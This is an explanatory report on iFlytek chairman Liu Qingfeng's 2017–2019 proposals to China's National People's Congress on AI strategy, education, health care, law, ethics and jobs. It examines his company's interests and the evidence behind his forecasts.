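# Liu Qingfeng's proposals to China's National People's Congress on AI strategy, law and ethics, 2017–2019

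## Who Liu Qingfeng is and what an NPC deputy's proposal can do

Liu Qingfeng is the chairman of iFlytek, a Chinese company that makes software for recognising, generating and translating speech. Between 2017 and 2019, as a deputy to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, he proposed a national AI strategy, AI laws, ethical guidance, and the use of AI in schools and clinics. The best documented of these proposals dates from March 2017. Four months later, on 20 July, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), translated into English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The timing suggests that Liu may have influenced the plan, but how likely that is depends on what a deputy's proposal can lead to and on who else was asking for the same things that spring.

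Liu came to speech technology as a student at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei. Students there founded iFlytek in 1999, during one of AI's slumps, according to *讯飞智能录音笔* (Peking University Management Case Center, 2020), a business-school teaching case. Fan (2017) reported in the China Daily article *Executive calls for national lab devoted to speech-based AI* that by March 2017 the company held more than 70 percent of the Chinese speech-technology market. Fan gives no source for the figure, which may well be the company's own. iFlytek was listed in Shenzhen and was pushing its products into education, health care, finance and city construction. Liu divided AI into computation, perception and cognition. He thought machines already rivalled people at the first two, and iFlytek was now working on machines that could understand what they heard.

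The company also had government partners well before 2017. According to iFlytek's *A.I.赋能 数字融合*, a slide deck from about 2019, it took the lead in August 2014 in a Ministry of Science and Technology project to build a machine that answers examination questions as a person would. In March 2016 it set up a joint laboratory with the Ministry of Education's examinations centre, and a month later its system for detecting telephone fraud went live in Anhui, the company's home province. The slides also show that by about 2019 it had a business in schools, hospitals and cities, with software that picks exercises for each pupil, diagnostic help for primary-care doctors, and control of traffic lights in Hefei.

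### A part-time legislature

The NPC has almost 3,000 deputies, who serve five-year terms and meet in full session once a year, normally in March. A much smaller Standing Committee meets about every two months and handles legislative business in between. NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, says in its *FAQs* that it is fair to call the full NPC a rubber stamp, because it has never voted down an item on its agenda. Deputies' deliberations can still lead to limited changes in the documents before them.

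The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) meets alongside the NPC. It is an advisory body and cannot pass laws, but its members also submit proposals, including 5,375 at the 2016 session (State Council of China, 2016). The two meetings are together known in China as the "two sessions", and during the ten days or so that they last, the press covers deputies and CPPCC members extensively. Technology executives sit in both bodies.

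Deputies keep their ordinary jobs under Article 5 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Deputies* (2015), and officials defend this as a merit of the system. Li Lianning, a former deputy secretary-general of the Standing Committee, argued that Western parliamentarians become career politicians who speak for interest groups, while part-time deputies stay close to ordinary people. Pekingnology, a newsletter by an employee of the state news agency Xinhua, cites his argument in *"Suggestions" and "Proposals" from Two Sessions* (2021).

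One drawback of this arrangement is that a deputy who runs a company can ask the state for policies that would help it, and many do. The newsletter's example is the chairman of a pig-farming group who asked the Ministry of Finance for special financing for large meat producers, and then advertised the request in the media. Its author could not establish whether any conflict-of-interest rule covers such requests. Article 46 of the deputies law forbids deputies to use their position to interfere in court cases or to seek personal gain from economic activities such as bidding. That wording covers a rigged tender much more clearly than a call for industrial policy. It was not unusual for Liu to ask the government to promote AI in schools and hospitals, but his company sold AI to both and stood to benefit.

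### Motions and suggestions

A deputy can submit a written request as a motion (议案), which calls on the NPC itself to act, or as a suggestion (建议), which goes to the public body responsible for the matter. Three texts governed motions and suggestions in 2017–2019: the 1982 Organic Law of the National People's Congress, the rules of procedure that the National People's Congress (1989) adopted, and the deputies law as amended in August 2015. The two older texts were still in force in early 2021, and the amendment history in NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on the Delegates* lists no change to the deputies law between 2015 and 2025.

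| | Motion (议案) | Suggestion (建议) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may submit it | At least 30 deputies together, or a whole delegation by majority vote | One deputy, or several jointly |
| Subject | A matter within the NPC's own powers | Any sphere of public work |
| Timing | Before or during the yearly session | Any time of year |
| Who deals with it | The Presidium, which runs the session, and the NPC's special committees | The responsible ministry or other body, through the Standing Committee's office |
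| Response | A committee report, by custom in October or December | An answer within three months, or six at the latest |

The time limit for answering a suggestion runs from the close of the session under the 1989 rules, but from the responsible body's receipt of the suggestion under the deputies law, where the longer limit is for complicated cases. Under the 1989 rules, an answer to a suggestion from the March 2017 session was due by mid-June, or mid-September at the latest. A deputy who finds the answer unsatisfactory can object, and the responsible body or its superior must then look at the matter again.

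A motion is harder to submit than a proposal, but it almost never reaches a vote. NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024) reports that in 45 years only one deputies' motion was recommended for debate at the session where it was submitted: a 1993 request from the Guangdong delegation about preparations for the handover of Hong Kong. Organisers fix the agenda in advance and do not want surprises. Only about half of the motions include the text of a law, so the NPC often has nothing it could pass.

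Instead, a special committee sends the motion to the ministries concerned, talks to the sponsors, and reports to the Standing Committee near the end of the year. A 2023 motion for an Artificial Intelligence Law had the usual result. Its sponsors raised safety, ethics and privacy. The committee replied that government agencies had done preliminary research, promised to study the main issues, and said the law might be included in a yearly legislative plan "when the conditions are ripe."

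In a 2017 study summarised by NPC Observer, the legal scholar Xing Binwen examined committee reports on 10,072 motions from 1983 to 2015 and found that motions still influence lawmaking indirectly. Some put a subject on the legislative plan years before a law appeared, as happened with the consumer protection law of 1993. Others kept up pressure on stalled projects. Xing also warned that nobody can measure how much motions shape the content of laws, because the NPC does not publish the motions.

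Suggestions are far more numerous, and they go straight to the people who write policy. At a press briefing, the State Council of China (2017) reported that its ministries had taken the lead on 7,873 NPC suggestions and 3,862 CPPCC proposals in 2016 and had finished all of them on time. The ministries had adopted more than 3,000 opinions from these and issued more than 1,300 policy measures. These are the government's own totals, and "adopted" can mean anything from a changed sentence to a new programme. The vice-minister of education, Shen Xiaoming, used the word "contribution" rather loosely when he credited deputies and CPPCC members with a contribution to all 81 education policies that the ministry had issued that year.

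Shen's other example is more convincing. Deputies and CPPCC members from western China had complained repeatedly that universities in the east were poaching their best academics, and early in 2017 the ministry issued a document discouraging the practice. Shen said their submissions had led directly to the document. The Standing Committee also picks 10 to 15 priority suggestions a year, merges related ones and supervises the response itself, according to Beijing News' *重点建议“打包”后由常委会督办* (2014). It handled suggestions on air pollution this way before the State Council issued its clean-air plan in September 2013.

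Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu and a CPPCC member, told Huanqiu (2017) that ministries answered proposals seriously, sometimes adopting part of an idea and sometimes explaining why they would not. He also described the government's choice of Baidu to lead a national engineering laboratory for deep learning as a response to his earlier "China Brain" proposal. He may be right, but he was judging the effect of his own proposal, and officials could have chosen Baidu for other reasons. The same uncertainty applies to any claim that Liu's proposals influenced policy.

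### Which kind Liu submitted in 2017

Chinese press reports called Liu's 2017 text a 议案, or motion. One report, by Zhao Guangli of China Science Daily, survives in abridged form in the USTC newspaper, Zhongguo Keda Bao (2017). Zhao gives the title, roughly "On systematically planning and accelerating the 'AI Plus' national strategy", and mentions nine recommendations. A motion legally requires thirty signatures or a delegation's vote, but Zhao names no co-signers or sponsoring delegation.

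The proposal's subject also makes it look more like a suggestion than a formal motion. Deputies submitted 514 motions at that session, 492 of them concerning legislation, according to Ai Lin's newspaper commentary *从人大议案看公民法治意识的增强* (2017). Liu's text asked mainly for things that ministries do, such as founding a laboratory, setting technical standards and recruiting talent abroad, and a legal framework was only one of its nine items. If it was a formal motion, it was either one of the 22 that did not concern legislation or a very loosely drawn legislative one. A suggestion seems likelier to me, but the title alone can't prove it, since thirty deputies could have signed the proposal without a reporter mentioning them.

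Writers mix up the terms easily.

The English translation of the 1989 rules uses "proposals" for both instruments, and even Pekingnology's careful explainer once uses the CPPCC's term, 提案, for an NPC motion. Liu more likely submitted a suggestion than a motion, but the evidence is not conclusive, so "proposal" is the safer word.

Records may exist that would show whether Liu submitted a formal motion or a suggestion in 2017. A formal motion should appear in the special committees' reports for that year, which the Standing Committee prints in its gazette. A suggestion should have received a reply from a ministry, and ministries were by then posting many replies online. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had posted more than 700 for the previous year. Such replies do not always name the deputy, which makes them hard to search.

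### AI policy as the session opened

Liu's slogan, "AI Plus", echoed the government's "Internet Plus", the idea of applying the internet across traditional industries. Premier Li Keqiang had introduced Internet Plus in his 2015 Government Work Report, the premier's yearly policy statement to the NPC. Just before the 2017 session, a commentary in Science and Technology Daily (2017) still presented it as an important force behind China's economic upgrading. In May 2016, as part of Internet Plus, the National Development and Reform Commission and three other central bodies had issued a three-year action plan for AI research, applications and industry. China therefore had an AI policy before Liu spoke, but not yet a national strategy devoted to AI.

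AI first appeared in a Government Work Report on 5 March 2017, in a brief reference. In the wording that iFLYTEK later reproduced on its slides, the premier called for faster development and commercial use of new materials, AI, integrated circuits, biopharmaceuticals and fifth-generation mobile networks. Liu held his press conference two days later, on 7 March. He may have written his proposal well before then, but what he told reporters could not have influenced the premier's report, which officials draft over months.

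Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi and also an NPC deputy, spoke before Liu Qingfeng that week. On 6 March he called for top-level planning of AI and argued that many industries would gain if it became a national strategy. Liu Zheng (2017), in *NPC deputy calls for national strategy to develop AI*, reported that Lei credited AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, with bringing AI to the public's attention. Xiaomi had announced an AI laboratory the year before and expected products from it within six months. Lei's other two proposals concerned retail and the expansion of Chinese technology companies abroad. Robin Li's AI proposals to the CPPCC were narrower. He wanted to use the technology to find missing children and ease traffic.

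In an interview that Xinhua's website published the same day, Deng Zhonghan, a chip engineer, NPC deputy and fellow USTC alumnus, called for a national AI laboratory, easier financing and an industry investment fund. Most of the detail in Zhongguo Keda Bao's reprint concerned chips. Deng asked the national integrated-circuit fund, which was concentrating on manufacturers, to support chip designers as well. He also wanted local funds, stronger protection of intellectual property and Chinese technical standards. He called the next ten years the critical period for AI.

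Each man's requests tended to relate to his own business, but Lei and Liu both wanted a national strategy, and Deng and Liu both wanted a national laboratory. A later policy containing either one could have come from any of them, or from officials who had been working on AI since at least 2016. Liu also made requests that do not appear in the reports on Lei and Deng, including an industry alliance, AI courses and training, and measures on law, ethics and the social effects of automation.

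## The case for a national AI strategy, and for AI in schools and clinics

In March 2017 Liu argued that AI would reach nearly every industry and be everywhere, like water and electricity, within five to ten years, and that the state should plan for it. He expected it to be used in education, health care, finance, transport and city management. He said China had made a good start, and that a national "AI Plus" strategy would let it keep its momentum and take a leading position in a new global industry.

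### The 2017 proposal

Of the proposal's nine recommendations, Zhao Guangli's report in Zhongguo Keda Bao names seven:

1. a national AI laboratory to support original research
2. an industry alliance to build up an AI "ecosystem"
3. a system of application standards and test methods
4. AI courses and a system of public training
5. social support measures and a legal framework
6. humanities research and ethical guidance
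7. a programme to recruit talent from around the world

Neither Zhao Guangli nor Fan names the other two, and Fan's shorter list for China Daily adds nothing to Zhao's. Zhao's list may still be complete, because it combines courses with training and social support with law, and Liu may have numbered some of these separately. The list ends with 等, which usually means "and so on" but can also simply mark the end of a list.

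Zhao describes the proposed laboratory as one for AI in general. Fan first describes it as "focused on artificial intelligence" but then says Liu asked for one on "voice- and speech-based AI technology", which is iFlytek's specialty. Zhao's version fits the proposal better, since the proposal's title and other items are about AI as a whole. Liu may well have talked mostly about speech when he met the press.

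Fan quotes Liu as saying that Chinese AI did not lag behind other countries' and that the key was to establish an ecosystem. In other words, he thought that China's technology was good enough and that the country was short of people trained to use it, ways to test it, rules for it, and research that would be useful only later. A single company has little reason to supply these, because its competitors would share the benefit, and it cannot supply some of them at all. iFlytek, for example, could not add a subject to the national curriculum or pass a law. Electricity, too, needed common voltages, safety rules and trained electricians before people could use it everywhere. Liu does not take the comparison this far in the press reports, but it is the best reason for treating the items on his list as one programme.

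iFlytek's own accounts give some support to the argument about research. When the company applied to issue new shares in 2018, it described a three-year project on core technology for perception and cognition that would cost about 1.2 billion yuan. In its August 2018 reply to the China Securities Regulatory Commission, iFlytek said that it had not estimated a return, because the project would produce nothing for sale. It expected the results to support all its other businesses. Few companies can afford research on those terms, which is a reason for public funding. But iFlytek was evidently willing to pay for this project without a national laboratory, so the case for public money is better for smaller firms and universities than for iFlytek itself.

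The forecast is harder to assess because neither Zhao nor Fan reports any evidence for the figure of five to ten years, and others in the industry were more cautious. Pony Ma, the chairman of the internet company Tencent and also an NPC deputy, said a year later that AI was still used mainly in specialised, narrow settings, according to ciplawyer.cn's *Tech giants make two sessions proposals* (2018). A slower spread would weaken the case for urgency more than the case for courses and standards, which take years to prepare anyway.

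### Schools and rural clinics in 2018

In March 2018 Liu renewed his call for AI Plus and asked for an innovation system led by companies. Yang Yuanqing, the chairman of the computer maker Lenovo and a CPPCC member, had made a similar request a year earlier. He complained that state research plans were disconnected from what companies actually did, and he wanted officials to consult companies more widely when planning for science and industry. By the time Liu spoke, iFlytek already had a role of this kind. According to a company announcement from December 2017, the Ministry of Science and Technology had approved a state key laboratory of cognitive intelligence, with iFlytek as its host.

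The education requests were more specific than those of 2017, when Liu suggested AI courses in schools and universities but, as far as Fan reports, did not say who would teach them. Tang (2018) summarises a China Education Daily account of the newer requests in *China Should Teach Basic AI Courses in Grade School, iFLYTEK Chairman Urges*. Liu now wanted basic courses from primary school onwards, core AI courses in vocational colleges and undergraduate degrees, and closer links between AI and other subjects. He also wanted better training for the primary and secondary teachers who would teach AI.

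The Ministry of Education had already added AI to the new curriculum standard for senior high schools at the start of the year, as Tang notes. The 2017 Plan had also called for AI courses in both primary and secondary schools, according to *中小学人工智能课程的设计原则与实践范例*, an article on course design by Lu Yu, Zhang Linan and colleagues (2021). So in 2018 Liu was mostly asking the ministry to carry out an existing policy and to begin with younger children.

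Liu's aim, in Tang's summary, was to produce more people with AI skills. That May, a student newspaper from the publisher of Science and Technology Daily put China's shortage at more than five million people and said that supply met less than a tenth of demand. Such figures depend heavily on who counts as an AI specialist. The newspaper also called qualified teachers the most important part of the solution, which supports Liu's request for teacher training. Primary-school lessons are a poor remedy for a current shortage, because a child who started school at six in 2018 would finish university around 2034. Courses in vocational colleges and universities could help within a few years. The better argument for starting in primary school is that every child will grow up with the technology, whatever their eventual job.

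Liu proposed using AI diagnosis in rural areas that were short of doctors. The service covered 50 counties in Anhui in March 2018, and the plan was to reach 105 that year. Doctors take many years to train, and many would rather not work in remote townships. Diagnostic software can be supplied to every clinic in a province at little extra cost, and it can help the doctors there, who may have much less training than hospital specialists. Pony Ma made the same suggestion in March 2018, for outlying areas with poor medical services.

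Patients would care less about how many counties used the software than about how often its suggestions were right and whether doctors followed them. Diagnosis alone also cannot make up for a missing doctor, because someone still has to examine and treat the patient. The proposal is most convincing for clinics that have a doctor but no specialist to ask.

### Infrastructure, research and talent in 2019

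By March 2019 China had its national AI plan, and Liu was talking more about putting the technology to use. *Efforts needed to support AI integration* (Ma and Ma, 2019) reports that he called AI a new kind of infrastructure and wanted more resources for strategic areas, including education and health care. He also asked the government to build AI infrastructure faster, according to *IFlytek chief urges AI innovation* (China Daily, 2019). These articles, like the longer interview in *2019年是AI规模化落地元年* (Xu, 2019), report what he told journalists during the session and do not give the title of a formal proposal.

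Liu told Xu why it was time to act. Twenty years earlier, he said, an AI company could rely only on its own inventiveness. Now a product also improved with the data its users generated, and China had an advantage in data. He expected 2019 to be the first year of large-scale AI use. The premier's Government Work Report had just introduced the phrase "Smart Plus" (智能+) for the upgrading of manufacturing, and Liu read it as AI combined with the internet of things (everyday objects and machines connected to the internet). Factories could use AI to work out what customers wanted and make personalised goods automatically. Cars and household appliances would be able to listen and speak.

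The timing also suited AI companies' commercial interests. Ma and Ma note that the AI investment boom was receding and venture capital firms were valuing start-ups more cautiously. Liu warned that companies unable to put their technology to use might have to leave the market that year. If the state treated AI as infrastructure, companies would gain a large customer just as private money became harder to find.

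Liu told Xu that current algorithms still had many limitations. Unsupervised training, in which a machine learns from unlabelled data, was hard to achieve in some applications, and machines could not yet take in large amounts of data and immediately improve themselves. He therefore wanted more research into the mathematics behind AI, including new methods of statistical modelling, and more basic research on the brain. He thought combining the two could produce one of the next breakthroughs.

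In the meantime, Liu expected people and machines to have to work together for a long time. He wanted China to promote this collaboration because it would bring AI into use sooner, and experience with real products could then inform basic research. Human oversight makes the case for AI in clinics and schools more modest and easier to defend. If a doctor or teacher checks the machine's work, it can be useful before it is fully reliable, provided they have the time and confidence to overrule it.

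The most detailed part of the 2019 programme was a scheme for training talent. Liu distinguished five kinds of worker and suggested a measure for each:

| Kind of talent | Measure |
|---|---|
| People with basic abilities | Stronger foundational subjects and general AI education |
| Researchers who make original discoveries | A programme to train scientists and recruit them from elsewhere |
| Industrial research and development staff | Shared platforms |
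| Developers of applications | A programme to train AI specialists for particular industries |
| Workers with practical skills | Skills training for the technicians of the AI age |

The scheme improves on the 2017 list's single item about courses and training, because shortages of research scientists and of technicians need different remedies. However, Xu reports no costs, student numbers or timetable, and does not explain what the shared platforms would contain or who would run them. These details about the platforms matter because iFlytek already ran a large platform for AI developers.

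### How much to leave to companies

Zhao Ziming, an analyst at the Beijing firm Analysys International, thought Liu was asking the government to do companies' work. He told Fan in 2017 that it was time for the large technology companies to take more responsibility for setting up the alliance and the standards, while the government's role was to offer "preferential policies". Robin Li of Baidu also called for preferential policies that week, to encourage the use of AI in other industries, according to China Daily's *Voices of entrepreneurs from the two sessions* (2017).

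Zhao's objection works well against the industry alliance. Companies can form one whenever they like, and the speech industry already had one. Fan quotes that alliance's forecast of a $10.5 billion global market for intelligent speech in 2017. Liu may have wanted a broader alliance with official standing, but neither Fan nor Zhao Guangli explains why companies needed the state's help to create it.

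Standards are a harder case because companies know the technology best, but a dominant company has an incentive to favour tests that its own products pass. Companies may also fail to agree on standards. In 2019 Li Jinbo, an NPC deputy and an engineer at the appliance maker Midea, told China Electronics News, which also ran Xu's interview, that the smart-home industry had no unified standards and risked creating "islands" of devices that could not work together. He wanted national standards and more support for Chinese companies in international standard-setting. A ministry could set standards when companies cannot agree, although it would probably depend on engineers from the same companies.

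Zhao Ziming also said that people might not trust AI to correct and mark essays, because machine recognition still had its limits. Schools that share this doubt need tests from someone other than the seller. That is a reason not to leave standards entirely to the industry, and it fits poorly with Zhao's advice. Liu's request for standards and test methods could have met the need only if an independent body ran the tests. Neither reporter says whether Liu asked for that.

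The objection does not apply to the rest of the list. Companies cannot write school curricula or laws, and they have little reason to pay for ethics research that might restrict them. Preferential policies are also not a particularly modest role for government. A tax break or subsidy costs public money and may reward companies for what they would have done anyway, whereas a good public test also helps buyers and new competitors.

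### What iFlytek stood to gain

Many of Liu's requests matched things iFlytek sold or planned to build. *营收高速增长，“平台+赛道”战略持续推进* (Cinda Securities, 2018) breaks down the company's 2017 revenue, and the August 2018 reply to the securities regulator describes its investment plans.

| Liu's request | iFlytek's business |
|---|---|
| A national laboratory, for speech AI in Fan's account (2017) | Speech technology, with a reported 70 percent of the Chinese market |
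| Application standards and tests (2017) | A planned testing and certification platform for voice products |
| AI courses and training (2017–2019) | A planned "AI University"; education products, 25.5 percent of revenue |
| Wider use of AI in cities (2017) | Smart-city projects, 19.2 percent of revenue |
| AI diagnosis in rural areas (2018) | Diagnostic software for primary-care doctors |
| Research in mathematics and brain science (2019) | No matching product |

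Education was the largest of the business lines that Cinda singled out. It brought in 1.39 billion yuan in 2017, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to another broker's note, *营收大幅增长，“平台+赛道”成果渐显* (2018). Liu's school proposals match this business less closely than they appear to. He asked schools to teach AI as a subject, which they could do without buying iFlytek's products. The company's education business consisted largely of examination systems, classroom software and online platforms for regional authorities, according to a third note, *业绩超预期，业务渐入良性循环* (2018). Liu's 2019 call for more resources to bring AI into education and health care was much closer to what the company sold.

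The planned AI University is a clearer case of overlap. iFlytek intended to spend 12.75 million yuan fitting out the university's premises and to buy the rights to technical and introductory courses. It told the regulator that the university would attract developers to its platform and help turn more of them into paying customers. About 7 percent of the platform's 518,000 developers were paying at the end of 2017, and iFlytek hoped to raise that share to about 10 percent, partly through the university's "user education" and brand promotion. Public support for AI training could therefore have brought iFlytek customers as well as employees.

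The company also planned to spend about 59 million yuan on equipment and construction for its testing platform, with acoustic laboratories in Hefei and Suzhou. Its revenue forecast includes no income from testing, so it probably did not see certification as a business. But a company that both sells and certifies voice products would have had considerable influence over what counted as a good product. These plans became public after Liu's 2017 proposal, and they do not show what he had in mind when he wrote it.

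On 10 January 2017, two months before the proposal, iFlytek's board said that AI had reached a critical window and that the company needed to invest more in "long-term barriers" in technology and applications. In business, barriers are whatever keeps competitors out. The board's secretary, Jiang Tao, quoted the resolution to investors in April 2018, according to the company's record of the meeting. Liu's public case was about a shared ecosystem and national leadership. The two aims are compatible if iFlytek's success is good for Chinese AI as a whole, but they conflict where open standards or easier access to data would help a rival.

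Liu mixed his roles as deputy and company head in public. During the 2018 session, he demonstrated iFlytek's translation device to a television reporter who was interviewing him as a deputy (Su, 2018, *NPC deputy Liu Qingfeng*). A year later, the article in which he called for more investment in AI also covered the company's new smart recorder and his remarks about a possible stock-market listing for Cambricon, a chip firm in which iFlytek had invested.

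The usual reply is that part-time deputies are supposed to speak from their own field. Someone who has spent twenty years on speech technology knows more than most legislators about where the research is stuck and which skills are scarce. Other executives at the two sessions also made proposals about their own industries. Zhang Tianren, the chairman of a battery company, asked for subsidies and tax incentives for battery recycling in 2019. All three of Robin Li's proposals that year concerned AI, according to China Daily's *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (2019).

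This is a fair defence of Liu for raising the subject, but it does not make him a neutral judge of it. For example, Robin Li told Huanqiu in a 2017 interview that people in aviation had thanked him for proposing to open up low-altitude airspace to make flights more punctual, because others would trust the idea more coming from an outsider.

Liu's requests for mathematics, brain science and teacher training would have helped his competitors about as much as iFlytek, so his commercial interest is little reason to doubt them. His claims about how soon AI would be everywhere and how ready it was for classrooms and clinics call for more caution, because the ministries that received his proposals could also become his customers.

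## What he asked for on law, ethics, jobs and personal data

Two items in Liu's 2017 proposal concerned the effects of AI on society. One covered social support and law, and the other covered humanities research and ethical guidance. Zhao Guangli's report in Zhongguo Keda Bao describes each in a single phrase. Fan mentions only "a legal system related to AI technology" and leaves out ethics.

The wording is vague in Chinese too. The usual term for welfare policy is 社会保障, "social security", but Zhao writes 社会支撑, which could mean help for people who lose their jobs to AI or the social arrangements AI needs to spread. Liu's forecast about jobs makes the first meaning more likely. "Guidance" (引导) suggests advice and persuasion more than binding rules. Neither reporter says who would be liable when an AI system caused harm, who would enforce the law, or whether Liu worried about AI escaping human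 control. The proposal may have answered some of these questions, since a newspaper summary of nine recommendations has little room for detail.

### What an AI law would have had to settle

Others were already discussing the details. On 7 March 2017, the day Liu met the press, a commentary in Beijing Youth Daily (2017) called for a law defining the duties of those who develop, operate and use AI, so that courts could tell who was responsible for an accident. It also called for protection for personal data, stronger review of AI programs, and a clear test for whether an AI system could be a legal person.

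Responsibility is hard to assign because many parties contribute to one system. Tian Haiping, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, listed developers, manufacturers, operators and telecom companies in a 2019 article reprinted by CICPA, the Chinese accountants' institute. He said there may be no single party to hold responsible after a traffic or medical accident. iFlytek's own products raise this problem. Liu said in March 2018 that the company's medical robot, then in use in Anhui hospitals, could work as a general practitioner and help doctors treat more than 100 kinds of disease. If a doctor follows a wrong suggestion from such a machine, the patient might reasonably blame the doctor, the hospital or the supplier.

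In a later, undated submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright, iFlytek argued that AI should not count as an inventor, because there is always a person behind the machine. It wanted the rights to go to that person or their employer, though in one answer it said the technology's creator might own works made with it. If liability for accidents followed the first rule, most of it would fall on the doctor, which would suit a supplier of diagnostic software. Under the second, a supplier that can own what its system produces would have a weaker case for escaping liability when the system goes wrong. But iFlytek was answering questions about ownership, and it may not accept either rule for liability.

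The same submission may explain why loss of control did not come up in 2017. iFlytek thought that AI would long remain "weak" and follow its operators' rules, and that only a later "strong" AI might innovate by itself or even control other AI systems. If Liu held this view in 2017, he would have seen little need for a law on the subject. But a commentary in Science and Technology Daily that March said that AlphaGo's victories over the best human Go players had revived old public fears of technology running out of control and machines taking people's jobs.

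### The jobs forecast

According to Zhao, *Science* magazine had predicted in 2016 that AI would replace 50 percent of the world's jobs by 2045, and 77 percent of China's. Liu said it might take less than 30 years to reach that level. Taken literally, his estimate agreed with the forecast, since 2045 was only 28 years away, though he presumably meant to sound more urgent.

The two figures seem to have separate origins, and neither looks like a prediction by *Science*. The first probably comes from Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, who spoke at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 2016. The association publishes *Science*, which may be why the magazine was credited, although *Science* may also have published an article that repeated both figures.

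The university's announcement, *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016), reports that Vardi expected machines to be capable of almost any human job within 30 years. He asked whether the global economy could adapt to unemployment above 50 percent. The press turned his question into a forecast. GeekWire reported that robots "may" put half of humanity out of work by 2045, and TechRadar's headline, *AI will take the jobs of half the world's population by 2045*, omitted the "may".

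The figure for China comes from the World Bank (2016), which estimated the share of each country's employment that was "susceptible to automation". Citi (2016) reprinted it in a report written with the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford University. The bank based its estimate on a 2013 study of American occupations, not on a survey of Chinese workplaces. In that study, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how likely each occupation was to be computerised, and concluded that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk over the next two decades, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Technology at Work v2.0* (2016). The bank weighted these probabilities by employment in other countries, as a note in Brookings (2017) explains. If half of a country's workers had jobs with a probability of 0.9 and the other half had jobs with a probability of 0.3, the estimate would be 60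 percent (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6).

So the 77 percent is an estimate of technical feasibility, and the bank did not tie it to 2045. Employers may keep people in jobs that machines could do, especially where wages are low. The bank allowed for this in a second set of estimates, adjusted for how slowly earlier technologies had reached poorer countries, but the 77 percent is unadjusted. It also excludes any new jobs that automation might create. Using American probabilities for China is also a problem, because people with the same job title may do quite different work in the two countries.

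Other researchers got much lower numbers. *Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation* compares the World Bank's 77 percent for China with 51 percent from the consulting firm McKinsey. The two sets of estimates shared only about 12 percent of their variance across the nine countries that both covered, so they largely disagreed even about which countries were most exposed. The World Bank's figure was highest for Ethiopia, at 85 percent, but McKinsey put Ethiopia slightly below China. A later paper, summarised in Peking University's *Effect of AI on China’s Labor Market* (2020), estimated that AI would displace up to 278 million Chinese workers by 2049, roughly a third of the workforce. Its authors stressed that the net effect would depend on how many jobs AI created.

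The two figures aren't comparable, because one came from a question about unemployment and the other from a calculation about occupations. Putting them side by side also makes China look unusually vulnerable. In the World Bank's figures, China was high but not far above other developing countries. India, Thailand and South Africa were all above 65 percent, while the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 57 percent.

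In Zhao's report, the forecast comes straight after Liu's appeal to seize the high ground of the global AI industry, and it serves mainly as a reason to hurry. If believed, it was an even better reason to plan for the people who would lose their work, but the report has only the phrase about social support on that subject. Robin Li said the same week that the state should prepare for changes in employment and that a four-day working week might come, but he also gave few details, at least as Science and Technology Daily reported him. Retraining and income support would be worth having even if the 77 percent forecast was too high and AI displaced only a fifth of workers. A government would mainly need a better forecast to decide how much to spend and how soon.

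Liu was far more specific in 2025, when he proposed a pilot scheme for AI unemployment insurance, led by the government and run commercially (Sun, *As AI disrupts China jobs, could a dedicated insurance fund protect workers?*). *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes a Beijing programmer who lost his job along with about 160 colleagues, two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace people in coding. In March 2026, Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, thought Beijing was still putting the spread of AI ahead of preventing job losses (Gulf Times, *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs*).

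### Privacy law and software for judges

During the March 2018 session, Liu said that the law on data security and privacy had room for improvement, but he did not specify what companies should no longer be allowed to do. The same week, he promoted a product that shows how much such a law would have to cover.

iFlytek was testing a system with the Shanghai High People's Court to help judges in criminal cases, according to Ma (2018), in *iFlytek developing AI-enabled system for legal purposes*. The work was part of a partnership that the company had signed with the Supreme People's Court in 2016. Liu said the software could check whether the evidence in a case was contradictory, and whether it was complete enough to support a sentence. It also identified the relevant laws, found how courts had decided similar cases, and suggested a sentence for the judge's reference. It handled four types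 of case: murder, theft, telecom fraud and illegal fundraising. Liu expected it to handle 79 types by the end of the year.

He put the software's accuracy at 97 percent, against 80 percent in Europe. The article does not explain what either figure measured or which European system he meant, so the comparison is of little use. The 97 percent is also hard to interpret because the software did several different jobs. If it refers to spotting defective evidence, and 97 of every 100 case files are sound, a program that approved every file would be 97 percent accurate without catching any of the bad ones. Suggested sentences are even harder to score, because the obvious test is agreement with past judgments, and a system could pass it by repeating the courts' mistakes.

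Criminal files contain some of the most sensitive information a state holds, about victims and witnesses as well as suspects. An adequate law governing this system would need to specify whether a private company may train software on the files, what it may keep, and whether it may use the results in other products. Defendants would need to know that software had assessed the evidence against them, and to have some way to challenge that assessment. The judge still made the decision, which is an important safeguard, but a busy judge may find it easier to accept the software's suggestion than to explain rejecting it, particularly when the supplier advertises 97 percent accuracy.

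Liu's remark about privacy partly conflicted with his company's interests, because stricter law could reduce the data iFlytek was able to collect. A year later he described China's data as one of the country's advantages in AI. Stricter law could also help the company if clear rules made courts and hospitals more willing to share data. Wang Xiaochuan, the head of the search company Sogou and a CPPCC member, made this argument openly in 2019. He asked for faster passage of a personal information protection law and a data security law so that the state could safely open more public data to AI companies, according to China Electronics News (2019). He put development first, with safety as a minimum requirement. Wang's request was more useful to legislators than Liu's remark because he named the laws he wanted and said they should govern how data was collected, used and passed on.

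### Ethics as a subject of its own

At the 2019 session, Robin Li and Pony Ma each made a proposal devoted to ethics. Li thought machines were ceasing to be mere tools and people needed to work out a new relationship with them. He said China was among the leaders in AI technology but had only just begun to discuss AI ethics and took little part in the international discussion.

He wanted a government department to bring together experts from different disciplines, AI companies, industrial users and the public. These groups would agree on principles that put people first, and leading companies would be responsible for applying them. China would also join international work on AI ethics and help identify early the "forbidden zones" (禁区) that AI should not enter. China Daily reports Li's view that AI would never surpass and dominate humans, but the article includes no argument for it.

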